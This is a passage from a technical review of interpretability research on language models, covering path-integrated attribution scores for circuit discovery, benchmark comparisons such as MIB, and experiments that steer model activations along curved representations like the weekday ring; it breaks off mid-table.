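Their alternative is to run the model many times with different values of the feature. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how steep the output can be, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a sensitive feature more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Most of those runs are needed because it isn't known where in the range the output might change. Patching with one chosen replacement value takes only one extra run, but it shows the effect of that value alone.

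## Do high scores find the components a behaviour depends on?

A score can misjudge the effect of changing one component and still help to find the group of components behind a behaviour. Suppose that two units do the same job, and either is enough:

$$G = h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$$

Both units go from 0 to 1, and so does the output. Setting one unit back to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there, so activation patching gives each unit an effect of 0. The gradient at the actual activation is also 0. IG on the joint path gives each unit 1/2, because the path passes through states in which neither is fully active. Discarding units with low single-unit effects would remove both, and the output would fall to 0.

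### Keeping the top scores and replacing the rest

To find a circuit, researchers score every component or connection, keep the highest-scoring ones, and replace the rest with their dataset means or their values on a contrasting prompt. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains. Let $m(C)$ be the average output metric when only the circuit $C$ keeps its own activations, $m(\bar C)$ the average when everything except the circuit keeps them, $m(M)$ the average for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when everything is replaced. The two usual grades are

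$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0, meaning that none of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Circuit completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

The example shows why both grades are useful. A circuit containing only $h_1$ has a faithfulness of 1, but its circuit completeness is also 1, because $h_2$ can produce the behaviour without $h_1$. Only the circuit containing both units gets a perfect grade on both measures.

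*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every connection with a single gradient and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. Researchers began using path integrals for this work in 2024, when Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG and Marks and colleagues used IG-activations to find sparse feature circuits.

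### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues tested whether a path integral is needed, using a subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should continue with "have" rather than "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number. The task has four sentence templates, some of which put a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each template, the researchers computed scores on 300 sentence pairs and graded the circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean. The output metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

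They compared IG-activations, which used ten backward passes, with RelP, the fixed-multiplier method described earlier, which needs only one. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. Llama has almost 459,000 such neurons at every word, and the researchers count the same neuron at two words as two units. IG-activations needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also did better for most other kinds of unit, but not for autoencoder features of the residual stream.

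The choice of unit also affected circuit size. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP layer outputs, even when IG scored both. An MLP layer's output is a mixture of its neurons, and its individual coordinates have no special role.

Real text rarely comes in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without the contrasting sentences, using a baseline of zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. The scores measured a change from zero, while the circuit test replaced activations with means. A mismatch of this kind badly disrupted Dhawan's rankings in the fly model. Here, RelP kept its advantage when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead, so the mismatch doesn't explain it.

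Arora and colleagues suggest that a ten-step sum may be too imprecise, so these results don't show that the straight path itself is the problem. Only a comparison with many more steps could distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers also used RelP on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The multipliers for the groups ranged from −4 to 4, so the experiment shows that these neurons can change the answer, but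 not how much they normally contribute to it.

### How RelP adds up without a path

RelP leaves the model's output unchanged and alters only the gradients. It treats attention weights, the lengths used for rescaling, and part of each activation function as constants. Everything left is either linear or a product of two linear functions. For a linear function, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding up gives the output exactly. For a product, the same sum is twice the output:

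$$f(x) = (a \cdot x)(b \cdot x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2f(x)$$

RelP's halving rule corrects this, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the scores satisfy the completeness axiom.

Some of these rules are equivalent to path integrals. Llama's activation function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 2.18. RelP holds $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ constant and gets $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$. IG from zero gives the same result because the function's average slope between 0 and 2 is also 0.88.

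The two methods handle rescaling differently. In the earlier example $h_1/\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$, IG's scores grew without limit as the path started closer to zero. RelP holds the square root constant and gives $h_1$ a score of 0.71 and $h_2$ a score of 0, even though raising $h_2$ would lower the output.

Attention has the same problem. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. RelP also lacks implementation invariance, because its scores depend on how the network computes a function. If a network computes $h_1h_2$ by multiplying two neurons, RelP gives each neuron half the credit, but if $h_1$ is an attention weight, $h_2$ gets all of it.

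The proof of completeness also requires a baseline of zero. With matched pairs, RelP multiplies its gradient by the change in activation instead of the activation. For $h_1h_2$ and a change from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1,1)$, each unit scores 1/4, so the scores sum to 1/2, but the output changes by 3/4. The 200-neuron result comes from this paired version, so completeness cannot explain its success.

### Benchmark results with and without integration

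Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that grades a method on circuits of many sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit containing the top fraction $k$ of the components or edges, its two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Higher scores are better for CPR (circuit performance ratio), and lower scores are better for CMD (circuit-model distance). According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD is suited to trying to explain everything the model does on that task.

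Arora and colleagues added RelP to the published CMD results for Llama 3.1. The components here are whole attention heads and MLP layers. ARC consists of school science questions, and MCQA is a simpler multiple-choice task.

| Scores | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, one gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Edges, IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
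| Edges, IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Edges, RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Components, one gradient | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Components, IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Integration didn't help on average for edges. A single gradient was already almost perfect on IOI and arithmetic, which left little room for improvement, so the differences in the averages came mainly from the multiple-choice tasks. The contrasting prompts are also close to the originals, so the gradient may not change much along the path between them. RelP's tie for first place slightly overstates its performance, because its reported score is the best of several variants.

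Integration reduced the average for whole components from 0.45 to 0.41, almost entirely because of IOI and arithmetic. Replacing a component changes the input of everything that reads from it, not just of one receiver as replacing an edge does. This larger change probably takes the model further from the point where a single gradient is accurate.

The result is partly due to the measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for a correct score. If a method correctly gives a harmful component a large negative score and ranks components by absolute value, that component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues found that the single gradient was less competitive with IG-inputs on CPR than on CMD.

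### Replacing the straight path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) blame the straight path for some of IG's failures. For one edge in the IOI task, they found the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They call this saturation and argue that it makes the scores unreliable.

A flat stretch of the path doesn't distort an exact integral, because it adds nothing and the steeper stretches account for the whole change. But it wastes steps, which matters when the approximation uses only five.

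EAP-GP starts at the actual activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the contrasting prompt. It averages the gradients at these points and multiplies by the total change in activation. Like IG-inputs, it does not account for how far the activation moved at each step, so its scores are not a path integral.

In GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges removed, the results were:

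| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. EAP-GP was also ahead on the other four tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

The improvement on IOI is large, but it is hard to credit to a better path between the two activations. In the published formula every step has length 1, so the path may not end at the contrasting activation, and adding steps makes it longer instead of making the sum more accurate. This may be why faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps, though the researchers attribute the drop to unstable gradients near the end of the path. EAP-GP seems to find useful places to measure the gradient,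 which is enough for a ranking but gives the individual scores no clear meaning.

### Learning the scores

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reached the top of the benchmark's leaderboard by combining three methods from the EAP family with one that learns which edges to remove. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, have since taken first place with a method that learns the scores themselves. Its CPR on the secret test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

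Each component $j$ has a score $s_j$, which starts at 0. At every training step, the program picks a random circuit size $k$ and gives each component a mask

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c)$$

with $c$ chosen so that the masks sum to $k$. A component's value is then $\alpha_j$ times what it computes plus $1 - \alpha_j$ times its value on the contrasting prompt. The program runs the blended model and adjusts the scores to improve the output metric. Because $k$ keeps changing, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size.

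At the first step all the scores are equal, so all the masks have the same value $t$. Averaged over $k$, the first update to a score is proportional to

$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_j}\,dt$$

minus the average of this quantity over all components. (This holds for plain gradient descent.) It is IG applied to the masks, with more weight on the middle of the path. After that the scores differ, so the masks no longer rise together and the path bends.

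*Matryoshka Attribution* also reran the older methods on twelve combinations of model and task. The table gives averages on the validation set. Compactness measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the alternatives, and higher is better. It gives small circuits more weight than CPR does.

| Scores | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Components, one gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Components, RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
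| Components, IG-inputs with 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Components, conductance with 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Components, patching one at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Components, IG-inputs with 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Components, Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Edges, IG-inputs with 5 steps | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edges, Matryoshka | 6.59 | 0.83 |

Integration clearly helps here for whole components, and the number of steps matters much more than Hanna and colleagues found for edges. For IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, going from five steps to ten raised CPR from 0.25 to 1.37. Ten steps were enough, since the average CPR with 30 was 1.29. A ranking gets a CPR of 0.25 if its circuits fail completely until they contain more than half of the components. One indispensable component near the bottom of the ranking would be enough to cause that. Good and bad methods differed mostly on MLP layers, which fits this explanation.

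Conductance and IG-inputs were almost tied on average, so the wrong speeds in IG-inputs seem to matter little for this purpose. But the two methods differed on some tasks, such as IOI in Llama, where conductance scored 0.62 and IG-inputs 0.39.

RelP did much worse here than in the subject-verb experiment. Letting gradients flow through the attention weights again raised its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 from 0.25 to 1.41, so holding those weights constant had hidden effects essential to the task.

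Ten-step IG also ranked components better on average than patching them one at a time, which measures each component's individual effect exactly. Most of the difference came from IOI in Gemma (1.59 against 0.76) and Llama (1.52 against 0.42). Components that can stand in for each other, as in the example at the start of this section, would produce such a result, but nobody has shown that they caused it here.

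Matryoshka's advantage comes from the learning. With learning switched off, it averaged 1.33 for components, about the same as ten-step IG.

However, its high CPR is a reason for caution about what the circuits explain. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so an average CPR of 6.59 means that the circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They keep the components that push towards the answer and leave out many that push against it. Since

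$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk \;\ge\; \left|1 - \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk\right|$$

The average CMD must be at least 5.59, far worse than the 0.74 of a random ranking in the Llama table. These scores suit a researcher who wants a strong subnetwork for the task, but they are a poor description of how the whole model produces its usual answer.

The subject-verb tasks show the same conflict at the level of single neurons. Matryoshka's average CPR was 6.50, compared with 1.81 for IG-inputs and 1.77 for a single gradient. IG-inputs scored highest of the three on compactness, with 0.68 against about 0.62 for the other two, so it was the best at finding small circuits that give the right answer. A variant of Matryoshka that trains more often on small circuits had a slightly higher compactness score, 0.69, but a lower CPR than standard Matryoshka.

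### Other contrasts and longer answers

All of these circuits depend on the contrast. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, point out that different contrasting prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. Their method uses no contrasting prompts and no path. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the EAP family or better. The test results still depended on a contrast, because the test replaced activations with their values on a corrupted prompt.

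Most circuit tests also look only at the model's next-word prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, apply path integration to whole chains of reasoning, where the outcome may be only whether the final answer is correct. That outcome has no gradient, so they use a technique from reinforcement learning. They take the gradient of the log-probability of each word the model wrote, weight it by how much better than expected the outcome was, and integrate from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual activation. They then rank neurons or autoencoder features by their average scores over a set of questions. Scaling up the selected components improved reasoning performance. This is evidence that the ranking finds components with some influence on the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model would fail without them.

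## What happens when a model is moved along its own curved representations?

Circuit tests can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but not whether the shape of that component's activations matters. To test this, researchers move a layer's activation along a chosen path and record how the output changes along the way. If the model relies on a curve, following the curve should affect the output differently from cutting across it.

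Engels and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the circles they had found for days and months. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions that involve counting forward through the week or the year. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Engels's team replaced the existing representation with a point on the circle. Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the circles to work out the answers, but they also mention earlier work on GPT-2, where the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that turned out not to be causal.

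Writing "Tuesday" onto a circle shows that the model can read a day from it, but not that the route between two days matters. In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues set out to test whether the route matters.

### Two curves for one concept

They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt after layer 28 of 32, and reduced it to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the Wednesday average. The activation manifold is a cubic spline, a curve of smoothly joined cubic pieces, that passes through these averages. For days and months, it closes into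 a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these lists by correct answer and took square roots, which places every distribution on a sphere, as in FRInGe. The spline through the averages is the behaviour manifold. For weekdays it is also a loop, because the model assigns most of the remaining probability to the days next to the correct one.

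Next they measured the distances between pairs of points along each curve and compared the two sets. The table also shows how well straight-line distances between activations match distances along the behaviour manifold.

| Task | Prompts | Correlation, along the activation manifold | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
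| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If the stops along a curve are about evenly spaced, the distance between two of them is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. Two such curves that pass through the ages in the same order will have a correlation close to 1, whatever their shapes. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order themselves for letters and ages, and read it off the positions of the activations for days and months. The comparison also involves no intervention, so it can't show that one curve affects the other.

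### Around the ring or across it

The main experiment moves the model from one average to another by two routes. Linear steering follows the same straight line as IG, while manifold steering moves along the spline. If $s(u)$ is the activation at position $u$ on the curve, and the averages have positions $u_0$ and $u_1$, the route is

$$\pi_{\text{man}}(t) = s\bigl((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\bigr)$$

Wurgaft and colleagues put the activation from each of 50 points on a route into the model, let it finish the computation, and recorded the output. They did this for up to 50 pairs of values per task, with 16 prompts each.

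Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, where most of the team works, shows this for weekdays.

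To put a number on the difference, they measured how far each output $p$ was from the nearest point $q$ on the behaviour manifold, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$D(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no tokens. The published figures are totals over the 50 points, and dividing by 50 gives the typical overlap at a single point.

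| Task | Total distance, manifold | Total distance, straight | Typical overlap, manifold | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The curve stays closer to natural outputs in all four tasks, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But for weekdays, the straight line also stays close to them for most of its length. An even mix of Monday and Thursday has an overlap of about 0.71 with a confident "Monday", which gives a distance of about 0.35. Fewer than three such points out of 50 would account for the straight line's total distance, so the weekday result probably reflects a brief jump between two ordinary outputs. For ages, the straight line's outputs are further from natural ones over much more of the path.

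The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Linear steering overwrites all of it, while manifold steering changes only the 64 PCA components and keeps the rest of what the prompt produced. This could give the curve an unfair advantage, but not in the weekday and letter tasks, which have only 49 and 48 prompts. Forty-nine points span at most 48 dimensions around their mean, so the 64 components already contain all the variation between prompts in these tasks, and manifold steering keeps none of it. The curve's advantage is about as large in these two tasks as in the others, so the difference in how much is replaced probably doesn't cause it.

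The experiment lacks a third route that runs in straight lines from each day's average to the next, in the same order as the spline. If this route did as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the averages and not from the shape of the curve between them.

"Natural" here means only that an output lies near the behaviour manifold, a spline interpolated between the seven clusters of the model's ordinary outputs on these questions. The spline passes near an even mix of Monday and Tuesday, so that mix counts as natural. An even mix of Monday and Thursday doesn't count, though a sentence about a meeting on either Monday or Thursday might well produce it.

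### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 target distributions along the behaviour manifold between two values and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from the straight line and adjusted ten control points until the outputs matched the targets as closely as possible.

They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold. For points $\pi(t)$ with mean $\bar\pi$ and nearest points $c(t)$ on the curve, the measure is

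$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\pi(t) - c(t)\|^2}{\sum_t \|\pi(t) - \bar\pi\|^2}$$

A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1. For weekdays, the optimised paths scored 0.77 and the straight lines scored 0.42. The corresponding scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

The search moved from the straight line towards the curve, although it had some freedom to end up elsewhere. It could adjust 32 numbers at each control point to match a weekday distribution with only seven free probabilities.

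However, those 32 numbers were the leading PCA components of the same activations that define the curve, so the search was limited to directions in which natural activations vary. The full activation has 4,096 dimensions and may contain quite different paths that produce the same outputs. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalized activations of unusual length. $R^2$ also doesn't measure drift in directions in which the curve doesn't extend.

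There is a simpler reason to expect the search to find the curve. The targets from Monday to Thursday include confident answers of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". An obvious way to make the model output "Tuesday" is to give it something like its usual Tuesday activation. A path that has to produce each day in turn would pass near each day's average activation in order, even if the points between those averages had no meaning in the model.

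### Three ways to measure length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all of this as a choice of geometry. A metric $G$ assigns a cost to small movements at each point of activation space, and the length of a path is

$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top\, G(\pi(t))\; \dot\pi(t)}\;dt$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the velocity along the path. Each method of steering then takes the shortest path under a different metric:

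- **Flat:** $G = I$, the identity matrix. Movement costs the same everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- **Density:** $G(h) = \bigl(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta\bigr)^{-1} I$. The energy $E(h)$ is low where natural activations are common, so movement is cheap there and expensive in empty regions. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how large the difference is.
- **Pullback:** $G(h) = J(h)^\top g\,J(h) + \varepsilon I$. The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the activation, and $g$ measures distance between outputs. Movement costs as much as it changes the output, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ for directions that don't change it at all.

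On a regular ring, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line. Under the density metric, the arc is therefore the shorter path if each unit of length counts more than 1.38 times as much in the interior as on the arc. From Monday to Tuesday, the arc is only 3% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses this ratio of curved to straight distance to predict when following the curve will help. Its curved and straight paths nearly coincide where the surface is locally flat.

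The researchers followed a spline they had already drawn instead of solving for shortest paths under the density metric, so the claim that the density and pullback metrics give almost the same paths is an interpretation of their experiments. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that a spline is the shortest path under the metric it induces. The same is true of any smooth curve, including one that visits the days in the wrong order, so being a shortest path under some metric is no evidence that a curve is the right one.

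### A grid of words and a car on a hill

To test surfaces as well as curves, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words around the grid, which was its only information about which words were neighbours. Its activations formed a curved sheet that preserved the layout of the grid. Distances along this sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the matching sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

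Moving along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid in one direction and hardly changed their position in the other. The straight route again made the predictions jump. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. This is a stronger case than the days of the week because these arrangements didn't exist before the prompt, so the model can't have memorized them in training. But the researchers used the true grid positions as coordinates when they fitted the sheet.

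The last experiment used a small video model trained on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the previous one and an action. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve through its activations, ordered by the car's position. When they moved the activations along this curve, the decoded frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. Moving them along a straight line instead produced a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to its destination.

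Those pictures are good evidence because the model's own decoder made them, but the numbers are weaker evidence. The output distribution over positions comes from a formula based on the distances from an activation to 128 points on the activation curve. The "behaviour" is therefore calculated from the geometry it is supposed to confirm. Matching a target distribution amounts to locating a point from its distances to known points, so it isn't surprising that the reverse search brought the path almost back to the curve. The path's average distance from the curve was 0.29, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

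### Beliefs about a bell curve

No weekday falls between Monday and Tuesday, so it is hard to say what the model should do halfway between them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a quantity that has intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly reproduced that distribution, with the right mean and spread.

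In the experiment, the standard deviation stayed at 100 while the mean varied from 300 to 700. The activations lay along a curve, and changes in standard deviation followed a separate curve. The next step was to try to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line towards 700 shifted the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Moving them along a spline through the average activations shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

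This test is cleaner than the weekday one because the researchers could give the model numbers that actually have a mean of 500 and see which activations and outputs it produces. On the straight path, the model's output differs measurably from its output on those numbers.

However, a wide distribution can also occur naturally. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through the list. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution first became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So when the evidence changes suddenly, the model doesn't follow the curve of constant spread. The spline is the better route for changing only the mean, but it's not necessarily the model's natural route.

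The shifts along the mean and spread curves also don't simply add up. When Sarfati and colleagues added them to predict the activation for a new mean and spread, the predictions didn't match the true averages. A researcher who wants to change both would have to map the whole surface.

*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, an independent reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the steering results and the failure of simple addition. Two findings about linear probes, simple classifiers that read the mean from an activation, were less well supported. The original study reported that interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 gave an accurate probe for 350, but the reproduction got clearly lower accuracy, even with the original code. It also found that an apparent drop in the probes' complexity at the last layer disappeared with a different training algorithm. Neither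 problem affects the comparison of straight and curved steering, but the reproduction used the same model and task, so it doesn't show that the result generalizes.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The most direct challenge to the weekday results came in October 2026. Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of ring but moved the model along it at layer 2, at the word for the day, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and changing quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft's team had found. The steps also appeared when Gupta and colleagues used the original weekday questions and steered at the day's name.

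They attribute the difference to how much computation remains. After layer 28, the model translates the activation fairly directly into word probabilities, so a small change in the activation makes a small change in the probabilities. After layer 2, the many remaining layers can amplify some differences and suppress others.

To measure the steps, Gupta and colleagues calculated how strongly a small push at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. For pushes along the ring, the effect at points between the days was 3.7 times as strong as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The large ratios are perhaps to be expected, since a model that distinguishes seven days has to switch from one to the next somewhere. The researchers also say it isn't certain that low sensitivity marks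 states the model naturally occupies.

Their search for inputs that fill the gaps is more convincing. They tried three possibilities:

- **Time of day.** Late on Monday might lie part of the way to Tuesday. Adding a clock time did shift the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
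- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. It stayed in line with one of the two days and didn't move around the ring towards the other.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from the web, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

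The last two measurements come from layer 28, where steering along the ring also looks smooth, although they were taken at the day's name or the end of a sentence, not at the answer to a question. So a model can respond smoothly to steering even if it rarely or never produces the states in between on its own.

An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues on the larger Llama 3.1 70B fits the result on uncertainty. Adding larger numbers to a weekday in the questions lowered the model's confidence in its answer, and the activations for each range of numbers formed their own circle. Moving the activations around any of the first three circles changed the day the model gave, and moving them from one circle to the next changed its confidence.

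This does not rule out continuous curves for other concepts. Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. The belief experiments are better evidence about continuous concepts, since their intermediate values occur in real inputs.

### The ring appears after the sum

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, studied whether the same Llama model uses the ring to calculate. It found that the model does ordinary addition rather than rotating around a circle with twelve positions for the months. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 into February.

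They showed this by patching. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the August question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of these transfers produced the predicted sum, counting cases where the model added 100 to it. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February.

Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the circle of days or months at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The circle that Wurgaft's team steered at layer 28 therefore holds a finished answer, and moving along it changes which answer the model gives but not how the model worked it out. This needn't contradict the earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues, because the day or month named in the question lies on a circle throughout the network, and changing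 it there would change what the model adds.

The addition also has a curved geometry. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, do most of the addition at that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons write to circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. Moving activations around these circles changed the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours, though the researchers had to multiply the change by ten. So the model uses these circles to count through the week, even though none of them repeats every seven days.

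## Can path-integrated scores show that geometry shapes behaviour?

The steering experiments measured the model's output along a route but did not divide the credit for it among units. An obvious next step is to compute path-integrated scores along the ring and the straight line, and treat any difference as evidence that the ring matters.

The sum of path-integrated scores can't show that geometry shapes behaviour, because it is the same for every path. By completeness, the scores on any path from $h'$ to $h$ sum to $G(h) - G(h')$. If moving from Monday to Thursday raises Thursday's logit by 9.5, the scores sum to 9.5 whether the path follows the ring, cuts across it, or passes through states that no input produces.

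### The running total is an intervention

Stopping the integral partway is more informative. The running total at time $t$ is

$$R(t) = \sum_i \int_0^t \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(s))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{ds}\,ds = G(\gamma(t)) - G(\gamma(0))$$

The right-hand side compares two interventions, setting the layer to $\gamma(t)$ and setting it to the baseline, with the rest of the run held fixed. Two paths with the same endpoints can therefore have different profiles of $R$ against $t$, which show how the network responds to the states between those endpoints.

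But gradients aren't needed to get the profile. Wurgaft and colleagues got it directly by running the model at points along each route. Integrating gradients at the same points takes more computation and only approximates the profile. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods don't measure causal effects without further assumptions. The running total measures a causal effect only because it equals the result of an intervention.

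On an ordinary prompt, the model produces one activation and passes it to later layers, rather than moving along a path. A profile describes how those layers would respond to a series of activations along such a path, so any claim about geometry based on the profile has to be about those responses.

What attribution adds is the split between units. The difference between two paths' splits measures interaction between units, and it depends on the coordinates.

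### Seven days on a circle

A small model makes this concrete. Place seven days at equal distances around a unit circle, and let $d_k$ be the position of day $k$. The model computes each day's logit as

$$\ell_k = 5\,h \cdot d_k$$

and converts the logits into probabilities with the usual softmax function. At day 0's own position, it gives day 0 a probability of 0.76 and each neighbour 0.12.

Now move the activation from day 0 to day 3, either along the arc or along the chord, the straight line between them. Halfway, the probabilities are:

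| Answer | Arc | Chord |
|---|---|---|
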